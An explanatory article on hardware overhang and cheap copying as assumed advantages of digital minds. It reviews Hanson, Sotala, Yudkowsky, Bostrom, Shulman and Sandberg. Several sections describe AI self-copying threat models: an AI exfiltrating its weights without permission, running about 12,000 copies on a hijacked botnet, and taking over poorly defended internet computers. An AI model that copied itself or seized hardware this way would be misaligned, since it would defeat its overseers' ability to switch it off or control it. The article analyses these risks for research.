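# Hardware overhang and cheap self-copying as assumed advantages of digital minds

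## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It might be an artificial intelligence that engineers built from scratch, or an upload, which is a hypothetical digital copy of a particular human brain. Between 2008 and 2014 several writers on the future of AI, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg, Kaj Sotala and Nick Bostrom, argued that the first AI to match a human would soon have many copies, because computers able to run it would already exist in large numbers and copies could fill them almost at once.

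Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or even three decades to become capable of productive work, and that raising one in the United States costs more than $200,000 over the first 18 years. Anyone who has a finished program's file can copy it, and the copy starts with everything the original learned. A country that wants a million more engineers has to wait a generation for them, but an AI that could do an engineer's job might be copied thousands or millions of times, as fast as someone could find computers to run the copies.

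The idea is still current. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "powerful AI" whose developer could use the resources that trained it to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such a system.

### How a model runs

Most of the leading AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable" in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". A model stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. A large model can have a trillion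 weights, and copying them to another machine copies the model.

Training is the process that finds a model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages of training, during which the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights using examples. This is slow and expensive. Inference comes afterwards, when the finished model takes an input and produces an output. An instance, or copy, is one running occurrence of a model, with its own task and text. A new instance does not go through training again, which is the present-day counterpart of Sotala's point about children.

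Training a model and running it (inference) both require arithmetic. One addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second. The argument uses both units, which are easy to confuse. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, but running a copy is ongoing, so its natural measure is a rate, in FLOP/s. Comparing the two requires deciding how long the copy will run. For example, a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

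The amount of arithmetic per token depends on how many of the model's parameters, or weights, are active. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes only through the most relevant parts of the network, so only the weights in those parts are active. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model therefore performs about two operations per active weight on every token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out, plus a further amount that grows with the length of the text. A model with a trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, needs at least 100 billion FLOP per token, and a copy that writes 35 tokens a second needs about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

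A copy needs memory as well as arithmetic. All of the model's weights have to sit in fast memory beside the processor, because the next token may use parts of the network that the last one skipped. At 4 bits per weight, a common compressed format, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB). According to specifications listed by Epoch AI, one Nvidia GB200 chip performs about 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which on paper is enough arithmetic for more than 2,800 copies of the model just described. But its memory holds about 186 GB, which is too little for the weights of even one copy. Engineers therefore connect many chips, 72 to a rack in Nvidia's standard design, and spread the weights across them.

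Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory can deliver data to the processor. When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. When it writes, it must produce one token at a time and fetch the weights from memory for each, so bandwidth is usually the limit and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Chips that do arithmetic faster don't always have more bandwidth. For example, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than a rack of GB200s, but both move data at 576 terabytes a second.

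Many instances of a model can use one stored set of weights at the same time, so a new "copy" on the same machines doesn't require a second file. Each instance does need its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the text it is working on. Epoch AI calculated the memory needed for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The weights take 500 GB. An instance with 8,000 tokens of text adds about 0.28 GB, and by the same formula one with 128,000 tokens adds about 4.5 GB. In Epoch AI's idealised estimate, a rack of GB200s writing 1,000 tokens for each of its users spends about 0.87 seconds fetching the weights for all of them together, plus about half a millisecond on each user's cache. The first instance on a machine therefore takes far more memory and time than each of the next few hundred, at least while their texts are short.

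The world's AI chips come in many models, so estimates of the total need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it as a chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two thirds of an H100, and a GB200 as roughly two and a half. The unit doesn't measure memory or bandwidth, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may have room for quite different numbers of copies.

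A count of copies can mislead, because the same chips can run a few instances fast or a larger number slowly. A million slow instances may get less done than a hundred thousand fast ones. Some estimates therefore convert a model's output into human-equivalent workers, where one worker is the output the estimator judges equal to a person's working day, on tasks the model can do. The restriction to those tasks is significant, because a model may do some of a person's tasks very well and others not at all.

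### The four premises

The argument from one digital mind to a sudden population of them has four premises:

1. Copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it.
2. When the first one exists, far more hardware exists than it needs.
3. The AI, or whoever controls it, can use that hardware at once.
4. Many copies bring a roughly proportionate gain in power.

Short names will help: the copying premise, the surplus premise, the access premise and the returns premise, in that order. A small formula shows how they fit together. Let H be all the suitable hardware in the world, h the amount that one copy needs, and a the fraction of H that the AI or its controller can use. The number of copies is then

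N = a × H / h

(Strictly, there are separate such quotients for memory, bandwidth and arithmetic, and the smallest sets the limit.) If the copying premise holds, the formula needs no other terms, such as one for a second training run or years of schooling. The surplus premise is that H/h is large on the day the first digital mind exists, and the access premise is that a is well above zero on that day. The returns premise concerns what happens once N copies start working.

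Of the four premises, copying is the one people tend to have in mind when they call software "easy to copy", and it is easy to overlook the other three. Sotala wrote that the advantage of copyability relies on there being enough hardware to run a large number of minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) likewise wrote in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that exact reproduction is easy and fast "provided computer hardware is available".

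If the condition fails, the first digital mind needs most of the world's suitable computers, so H/h is close to one. Its owner can store the weights on any number of disks, but there will still be only one mind, because a file on a disk does no thinking. *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, describes this case as the alternative to an overhang (the usual name for the surplus). In its description, the software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap, and the first powerful AIs are expensive and stay rare.

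Suppose there is hardware for a million copies of an AI, but other people own it and are using it. The AI's controller could run 10,000 copies with access to one per cent of the hardware, but only one with access to a millionth. The copying premise and the surplus premise are true in both cases, so they don't by themselves determine how many copies will run.

The returns premise can fail even if all the earlier premises hold. A million copies can answer a million unrelated letters in the time one copy takes to answer one, so the gain is proportional to the number of copies. But the copies may be of little use for a job in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, or for an experiment that takes six months however many minds are watching it. Amodei describes copies that can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would, and he warns that the response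 time of the physical world may hold the AI back.

The copying premise could also fail on its own, though this is harder to imagine. If what a machine learned depended on the physical peculiarities of its chip, every new machine would need its own training, no matter how many idle chips were available.

The words "at once" matter because the claim of 2008 to 2014 was about a population that appears in machines that already exist. Shulman and Bostrom noted that digital minds could also multiply exponentially even if people could afford only a few at first, because manufacturers can build new hardware quickly as long as what it produces pays for it. This growth needs no surplus hardware at the start, but it can go no faster than people can make chips and build data centres, which would give others time to notice and respond.

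### Who makes the copies

The access premise has two subjects, "the AI, or whoever controls it", and they are in very different positions.

A developer that has just trained a model usually still has the computers that trained it, so it can stop training and start running copies ("developer-made copies"). This is the situation in Amodei's essay and in a calculation on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. According to the calculation, whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For developer-made copies, meeting the access premise takes little more than a decision by the company, though even a company can't freely reassign every chip that runs its models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of the computing power they use from cloud companies. Part of it serves customers through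 the cloud companies' own services, where the developer may lack the operational control to move it to other work. The developer also loses the revenue from any chip it takes away from paying customers.

Self-made copies are those an AI makes of itself without its developer's permission. The AI would first have to access its own weights and move them out of the developer's systems. It would then need machines with enough memory to hold them, and a way to keep using those machines after their owners noticed the load or the bill. Sotala suggested that an AI could buy the hardware legitimately, perhaps through a front company, or take it by hacking and malware. Success either way could lead to what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

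The copying premise is the same whether a developer makes the copies or the AI copies itself, but the relevant hardware surplus differs. A developer can use its own data centres, while an AI acting alone has only the hardware it can rent or break into, much of which may be too small or too scattered to hold the model. The gain in power also goes to different parties. A million obedient copies made by a developer make the company more powerful, which might worry a government or a competitor even if neither feared that the AI would rebel. A much smaller number of self-made copies would be alarming because switching off the original would no longer switch off the AI.

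Some cases look mixed because AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can delegate parts of a task to other agents, so an instance may start further instances during normal work. These new instances belong with the developer-made copies if the developer allows them and can shut down the machines they run on.

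## Why a digital mind was expected to copy itself cheaply

The copying premise is older than the argument about surplus hardware. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) supposed that computers might match the brain's processing power well before anyone could write a program as intelligent as a person. By then, neuroscientists might understand the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, well enough to model each of them. They could then take a brain apart and rebuild it in software without knowing how the whole thing works, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. The resulting "upload" would have the original person's skills, so somebody would want to employ it.

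Hanson thought the most dramatic consequences would come from copying. If a technician reads the state of an upload's brain and writes it into a second artificial brain, there are two trained workers. They are identical at first and drift apart as their experiences differ. The second needs no childhood or professional training. Hanson concluded that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, as long as someone paid the factories.

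Every new upload in this scenario runs on a newly manufactured machine. The idea that copies might suddenly fill computers bought for other purposes came later.

### Training one worker and copying the result

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson roughly estimated that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The first copy costs so much less than the original because nobody has to repeat the research. The later drop presumably comes from mass production, which takes time and many customers.

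Hanson also expected employers to train a few machines intensively and copy the best of them, instead of training workers one by one. Educating the copies would then cost no more than a software update. Spending $100 million to train one human surgeon would be absurd, but the same sum spread over a million copies of a trained machine comes to $100 each.

A copy that costs little to make can still be expensive to hire. In 1994, Hanson compared training uploads to the software business, where a company charges far more for a copy than it costs to make, because it has to recover what it spent on the first. He also expected cheap copying to help thieves, since pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions of illicit copies and work them as slaves.

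Today's language models are in one respect easier to copy than Hanson's uploads would be. Each upload occupies its own artificial brain, whereas hundreds of instances of a language model can share one stored set of weights. What an instance has learned during a task is in its text, so copying an experienced instance requires the text as well as the weights, but 128,000 tokens of text take up only about half a megabyte.

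### From uploads to AI

Sotala applied the argument to AI as well as uploads, and wrote that copying a digital mind is very quick and costs nothing except access to the hardware it runs on. Sotala compared the limit that hardware places on the number of digital minds to the limits that food and medicine place on the number of humans.

Sotala also discussed some uses for copies that Carl Shulman had suggested. An employer could save a copy of an upload while it was rested and keen to work, then delete the upload when it tired and start the rested copy in its place. A mind that wanted to improve itself could make thousands or even millions of copies, change each in a different way, test them at length and delete the ones that showed no benefit.

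Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar case in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), calling the advantage "duplicability". They quoted their colleague Steve Rayhawk, who liked to describe AI as instant intelligence that needs you to "just add hardware". Designing the first AI would take a great deal of research, but making another would only require copying the software and having a machine to run it. Their main addition was that improvements can be copied too, whereas a person who gets better at a job through study improves only themselves. If one AI becomes 10% better at earning money from a given amount of hardware, its owner can copy it to every machine running the older version, making the whole population 10% better.

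Shulman and Bostrom later described what the same process would mean for older versions. They pointed out that a copy of the newest edition can immediately replace any deleted digital mind. Owners would have a financial reason to erase "obsolete" minds often, and a population might consist mostly of minds with very short lives. If such minds have interests of their own, this could be a serious wrong.

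Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists duplicability among ten advantages of digital minds. In the passage that appears as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that anyone who has the software can quickly make enough faithful copies to "fill the available hardware base". A newborn's brain, by contrast, contains nothing its parents learned. Bostrom lists shared goals and shared memories as separate advantages, so duplicability in his account only increases the number of minds.

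Muehlhauser and Salamon also wrote of digital minds filling the available hardware base. Their sentence combines the fact that software is easy to copy with two claims about hardware, that there is a large base to fill (the surplus premise) and that it is available (the access premise). The ease of copying a file is not evidence for either premise, but a reader who has watched a computer duplicate a large file in a few seconds may accept all three claims at once.

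Shulman and Bostrom mostly explored what would follow if the copying premise were true. They argued that population changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman called AI reproduction "rapid, cheap, and potentially industrial" and asked which human institutions depend on people reproducing slowly. Voting does, because if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country has to give up one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Universal basic income has the same problem, because a government can't promise everyone an income and also let anyone create a million new claimants in an afternoon. Hanson had expected voters to want a ban on copying uploads, but he recommended taxing the copies instead.

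### Sotala's 12,000 copies

Sotala went further than the others and estimated how many copies an AI could make of itself by breaking into other people's computers. The model was a botnet, a network of ordinary computers that an attacker has infected and controls from a distance. The largest estimate Sotala cited for a botnet was 350,000 machines. For the power of each machine, Sotala turned to Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to scientific research. In January 2012 it had 290,000 active clients and could reach about 10^15 FLOP/s. Sotala assumed that future home computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind would need 10^13 FLOP/s. The steps are:

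- 10^15 ÷ 290,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^9 FLOP/s for each client in 2012
- 3.4 × 10^9 × 100 = 3.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s for each future home computer
- 3.4 × 10^11 × 350,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole botnet
- 1.2 × 10^17 ÷ 10^13 ≈ 12,000 copies

In the formula N = a × H / h, a × H is the hardware the AI can use, here the botnet's 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and h is the amount one copy needs, here 10^13 FLOP/s.

Sotala called the estimate relatively conservative because it assumes an AI no better at hacking than the best malware authors of the time. But the second step has a serious problem, because a future home computer supplies 3.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s and a mind needs 10^13. No single machine among the 350,000 could run a copy, so the AI would have to split each copy across about 29 homes.

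Folding@home could use scattered computers because its organisers gave each one a piece of work to finish separately and send back. A mind may not divide into separate pieces like this. If each step of its thinking needs results from all 29 machines, they must exchange data continually over home internet connections, and the copy can think no faster than the slowest connection allows. It also stops if any owner turns a computer off. If each machine were on 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 29 would be on together less than 5% of the time. Spare machines could fill the gaps, but then there would be fewer than 12,000 copies.

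The calculation also counts only arithmetic. Sotala gave no figure for the memory a mind would need.

The inputs are uncertain too. Sotala cited another study that found a botnet's effective size rarely exceeds a few thousand machines. With 3,000 machines, the same method gives about 100 copies. The computing power one mind needs affects the result far more. Sotala assumed 10^13 FLOP/s, which falls between two estimates published in the 1990s, 10^11 by the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^14 by Bostrom. For uploads, Sotala cited a range of 10^18 to 10^25 from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. The table applies each of these figures to the same botnet.

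| FLOP/s for one mind | Home computers per mind | Minds the botnet could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (Moravec) | 0.29 | 1.2 million |
| 10^13 (Sotala's assumption) | 29 | 12,000 |
| 10^14 (Bostrom) | 290 | 1,200 |
| 10^18 (upload, low estimate) | 2.9 million | 0.12 |
| 10^25 (upload, high estimate) | 29 trillion | about a hundred-millionth |

By Moravec's estimate, each home computer could run three minds, so no mind would need to be split across computers. Even by the lowest estimate for uploads, the entire botnet couldn't run one. The figure of 12,000 is therefore best read as an illustration of the method. Copying is equally easy in every row of the table, but the number of copies the botnet could run ranges from none to more than a million.

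### How the price of hardware limits copying

Hardware costs money, so anyone who pays for copies will eventually stop making them. Hanson worked this out in 1994 with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. She will agree to be copied if the copy can expect a life worth living, which depends on what it will earn. The copy can even take on a loan for its new brain and body if its wages will cover the repayments. But each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their wages down. She and others like her keep making copies until wages reach the lowest level that any of them will accept. By then, many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of one upload.

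Hanson thought uploads might limit their population for a while by refusing to make copies that would live badly. But the uploads with the fewest scruples about low wages would make the most copies and would soon be the majority. Wages could then fall close to subsistence, which for a digital mind means the cost of its hardware and power. An AI whose owner decides how many copies to run would reach that level sooner, since the owner doesn't need the copies' agreement.

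The number of copies worth running depends heavily on that cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trade employs a million people at $100,000 a year, a total of $100 billion. An AI can do the job equally well, and customers keep spending the same total even if the work gets cheaper. If the hardware for one copy costs $1,000 a year, the trade can support 100 million copies. At $50,000 it can support two million, and above $100,000 there is no reason to make any.

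A single owner might stop making copies well before the profit is gone. Hanson suggested that a family of copies could decide together how many more to make, to keep their price up. A company that has the only copy of a model's weights is in the same position. It makes more money by running fewer copies at a higher price, at least until a competitor has a model as good.

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about AI and nanotechnology, took the economic objection further in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He was arguing against the fear that an AI might improve itself overnight, but his reasoning also applies to copying. An AI has limited resources and, like any investor, must decide how to use them for the best return. Hall estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved AI at the rate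 of Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips. One human-level AI working alone would contribute a 30,000th of that, or roughly 0.002% a year. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware.

An AI in this position can multiply, but only as fast as it can pay. If the hardware for one copy costs $50,000 and a copy makes a profit of $50,000 a year, the population doubles every year and takes 20 years to reach a million. If each copy makes $500,000 a year, it earns the price of another in about five weeks, and a million copies take two years. (Both figures ignore the fall in wages as the copies multiply, and also loans, which would speed things up.)

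The limit in this objection can still be very high, as Hall's own numbers illustrate. He imagined 30,000 researchers who create an AI able to do their jobs, then resign and are replaced by 30,000 copies of it. Their salaries pay for the copies' servers. The same money buys more computing power each year as prices fall, and Hall assumed that the software improves about as fast as the hardware, so the effective workforce slightly more than triples each year. After ten years, the 30,000 AIs are doing the work of about 5 billion people, more than the entire human workforce.

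Hall offered this as an upper bound and didn't expect it to happen. He noted that growth of this kind usually levels off and that the slowest-improving component holds back the rest. The 5 billion figure measures work, not the number of copies, because about half of the exponential growth comes from better software. If only the hardware improves, the same arithmetic gives about 12 million after ten years, which is still 400 times the starting number and doesn't depend on stealing computers or finding idle ones.

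After a conversation with Hanson, a blogger at Econlib summarized his view that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist, while humans continue to live well above subsistence. Sotala added that individually poor copies could still control a great deal of wealth as a group, if they could co-operate. In Hanson's growth model, presented in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human workers' wages rise at first, while computers do only some jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable. Once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

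Physical limits would still matter. Hanson suggested that, with enough power and cooling, billions of uploads could live and work in a single high-rise building, each in a body about 7 millimetres tall and running roughly 260 times faster than a human. He estimated that each would use about 16 watts. A billion would therefore use 16 gigawatts, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors.

The reply answers a claim about how large the population could eventually become, but it gives less support to the claim that copies would appear at once. When the first human-level AI appears, the world will have a fixed number of suitable chips, and factories will need time to make more. If copies are profitable, everyone who can run them will bid for the same chips, and the rent will rise until only the best-paid work covers it. Hanson observed that employers also need time to find a use for new workers,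 because every job is a little different. The price of hardware is therefore likely to restrict copying most in the early period, the period the argument of 2008 to 2014 was about.

Someone who doesn't pay for the hardware, or doesn't need the copies to earn anything, can ignore the limit on wages. A botnet costs its controller almost nothing to run. A government might want a million copies for a war, and a political movement might want them for their votes. Hall considered an AI that ran on a laboratory's equipment without having to pay for it, but dismissed the case because AI laboratories had so little equipment. This was reasonable in 2009, but companies now train the leading models on some of the largest collections of chips in the world.

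*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) considers the possibility that Sotala's condition fails and there is not enough hardware for many minds. Copying is central to the essay's case that AI would move quickly from human level to something far beyond it. Human geniuses have to be "rebuilt from scratch every generation", but an AI that became a world expert in some field could be copied to create a whole community of experts. If the first such AI needed a world-class supercomputer, however, a massive effort might produce hundreds more of these machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. The essay predicts that copies would then multiply slowly at first, and faster as hardware became cheaper.

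## What a hardware overhang is and when one should be expected

AI Impacts defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" when developers finish the software for them. Loosemore and Goertzel considered the opposite case, in which the first human-level AI needs a world-class supercomputer.

AI Impacts gives no number for "many". Its one-line summary describes hardware that people can divert to AI, which would also include the access premise. Its fuller definition requires only that the hardware exist, and treats repurposing as a further condition. The fuller definition is more useful here because it separates the existence of the hardware from access to it.

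### Yudkowsky's unused resources

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a "hard takeoff", an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Some concerned existing resources that nobody was yet using well.

An AI could improve itself much faster if it suddenly gained more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take another fifty years. It then studies the code of operating systems and routers, and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. It might also rent machines, if it found work that paid for them. He allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would still cut fifty years to five. Each later improvement would also apply to 10,000 times as much hardware. He compared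 this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can start a chain reaction.

He also contrasted it with evolution, which took roughly five million years to enlarge the brains of humans and their ancestors about fivefold. A successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

A less obvious resource was the serial speed of processors, the rate at which they can perform one step after another. A neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, 20 million times as many. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallel machinery only makes up for its parts being slow. If so, a well-designed program on a midsize cluster might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain.

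This speed has not carried over to language models in the way he imagined. At 35 tokens a second, a 2 GHz processor runs through about 57 million cycles per token, because each token takes billions of operations and a fresh pass through the weights in memory. A rate of 35 tokens a second is still about ten times as fast as people talk, but far less than 20 million times as fast.

Yudkowsky's remaining example was data. He thought humans had used their existing experimental results inefficiently, so a better mind could presumably learn a good deal from them before it needed new experiments.

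None of this requires an AI to copy itself. Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a single AI growing larger, and he doubted that many smaller minds would match one large one. Later writers imagined the same hardware running many separate minds. In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used the term "computing overhang" for the cheap computing power that would exist if Moore's law continued while the software proved "fiendishly difficult" to write. They expected AIs to spread across this hardware and soon outnumber people.

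### Bostrom's version

Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, where he asks how quickly an AI might go from human level to far beyond it. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort that people or the AI put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Adding hardware is one way to improve an AI, and Bostrom expected it to be fairly easy.

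In the short term, twice the money buys twice as many computers, which can run twice as many instances. Cloud computing removes the wait for delivery. But the cost of scaling up depends on how much hardware the program already uses. Bostrom estimated that a million dollars would be enough to scale up a single-PC program by a factor of thousands, whereas a program that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up.

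Over a somewhat longer period, demand from digital minds would push up the price of hardware, though if only one project had the technology, it might be a large enough buyer to keep the price down. Chips designed specially for the AI might give a one-off gain of 10 to 100 times. Bostrom concluded that when human-level software arrives, there may already be enough computing power "to run vast numbers of copies at great speed". He also named two related possibilities: a "content overhang" of existing material, such as the internet, that an AI could absorb once it reached human level, and an "algorithm overhang" of software improvements that people have already designed.

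Bostrom also noted that the surplus might not appear if a large project built the first human-level AI on expensive supercomputers after Moore's law had run out. This is partly why he didn't rule out a slow takeoff, though he thought a fast or medium one more likely.

Participants in an online reading group on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, objected that if extra hardware is cheap and makes an AI better, its developers will buy it while the AI is still well below human level, rather than wait until it matches a person. They made the same argument about content, since an AI that can read extremely fast would have read most of the internet before reaching human level. One participant replied that a human-level AI might earn or steal hardware its makers could never have obtained, but thought this plausible only for a tiny project, not a government one.

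The objection has proved right about content. Developers were already training language models on a large part of the internet's text when the models were far less capable than they are now. Whether the objection is right about hardware depends on what delays the first human-level AI, a question Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had already considered in 2010.

### Shulman and Sandberg's fork

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument that several well-known AI researchers and commentators had made for expecting human-level AI around the middle of this century. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gives one version:

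1. Moore's law will make processors with the power of a human brain cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, somebody will build human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly produces better AI.
4. The explosion will therefore happen by 2070.

Critics usually dispute the second step, because people can have fast computers without knowing how to write a mind. Shulman and Sandberg reviewed the evidence and found that in many fields better hardware was only weakly connected with better AI. It had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical rise in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggested that progress might depend on rare insights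 and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

The two of them then worked out what would follow if hardware was the bottleneck, and what would follow if software was.

Suppose hardware is the bottleneck, so researchers know roughly how to build the AI but are waiting for a powerful enough machine. They will start as soon as they can afford one, so the first AI will run on something like the largest supercomputer of its day and use nearly all of it. This leaves little computing power for copies, and the number of AIs can grow only as fast as people can get more hardware.

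Suppose the last obstacle to building a digital mind is software. Hardware passes the level a mind needs and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, one copy needs only a small part of the project's existing computers. The rest can immediately run more copies, or a faster or larger version of the same mind.

The size of the overhang depends on how long the software takes. Bostrom cites a version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which means that a fixed budget buys about ten times as much every five years. If the software is ready when the project can just afford one copy, it starts with one. If the software is 15 years late, the same budget runs a thousand copies on the first day, and if it is 30 years late, a million. The project whose software was on time could also reach a million copies on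 that budget, but only 30 years after its first. (This assumes that the software never becomes more efficient.)

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI should arrive gradually if it comes early and abruptly if it comes late. Someone optimistic about software should expect AI fairly soon, followed by growth that is at first no faster than Moore's law, while a pessimist should expect it late, with a very sharp rise. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for AI arriving both late and smoothly.

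This is a problem for people who see little reason to prepare because they think human-level AI is far away. If software causes the delay, a longer wait makes the eventual change more sudden. Sandberg feared that most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough after decades of disappointment, and that developers would have little time to make the AIs docile and strong incentives to compromise on safety to be first. Bostrom also worried, according to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, that more spare hardware would make it harder to restrict how much of it an AI can reach. Small projects would also have a better chance of succeeding, and they may be less careful.

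Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to. He preferred speeding up work on uploads so that they would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if the neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, computers would keep improving in the meantime, and the first upload would still arrive with a hardware overhang.

One problem with the argument is that it sets the limit at what a single project can afford. Suppose the first AI fills all of its developer's machines, but these are only 1% of the suitable hardware in the world. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning holds for the developer's own machines, which have no surplus, but the surplus elsewhere could run 99 more copies. The developer might be able to rent some of it quickly, since an AI that had just matched a human would attract a lot of money.

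### Better algorithms on the same machines

Some writers use "overhang" for a gap that comes from inefficient software. *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

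In the formula N = a × H / h, accumulating hardware raises H, and a better algorithm lowers h. Either can turn one copy into a hundred. Factories take years to make a hundred times as many chips, but an owner can install a better algorithm on existing chips almost as soon as somebody finds it.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) measured a gap of this kind in chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke wanted to find the slowest computer that could play as well as Kasparov when running a modern program, Stockfish 8. He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slower versions of itself and several older programs. He imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game, then used old benchmarks to work out which real machines these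 limits corresponded to.

Kasparov's Elo chess rating was about 2,850. Stockfish reached that rating with 68 million instructions per second, and a desktop computer with a 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million. So the right program would have let an ordinary desktop play at the champion's level three years before a supercomputer beat him. Stockfish would have rated about 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop, according to the follow-up *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Hippke estimated that the overhang peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

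This shows what a 1994 computer could have run, not what anyone could have written at the time. Stockfish's programmers had two more decades of ideas and much faster computers for testing them. Hippke also gave every simulated machine the same amount of memory, which may be unrealistic for the oldest. The gap shrank on very slow computers, because no algorithm can do much with so few steps.

Chess programs based on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, did worse than Stockfish when Hippke moved them to slower hardware. Some old machines may be unable to run them at all. Hippke pointed out that if advanced AI depends on special chips or large memories, the many older computers without them won't be able to run it, and the overhang will be smaller until manufacturers have made more suitable computers.

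Inefficient software could also produce an overhang where Shulman and Sandberg expected none. One participant in the reading group argued that the first working version of an algorithm usually uses its hardware far less efficiently than it could. Programmers spent eight years learning to exploit the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, for example. If the first human-level AI needs all of its developer's machines, but somebody later reduces the computation it needs by a factor of a hundred, the same machines can run a hundred copies. Whether this counts as "at once" depends on how long the improvement takes, and the AI might be able to help with it.

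### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

People also use the word "overhang" when arguing about whether governments should pause AI development. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI for five years and then lift the ban completely, while chips keep improving. Developers could then train new models with much more computing power than before, and AI might quickly catch up with where it would have been without the ban. If so, the pause would have replaced several years of gradual change with a short rush, leaving safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. This argument is mainly about training larger models, whereas the argument of 2008 to 2014 was about running copies of a finished one, although the same chips might do both.

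AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress to see whether this happens in practice. Most of the graphs came from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. A good precedent would show steady progress, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a ban, then rapid catch-up made possible by better inputs.

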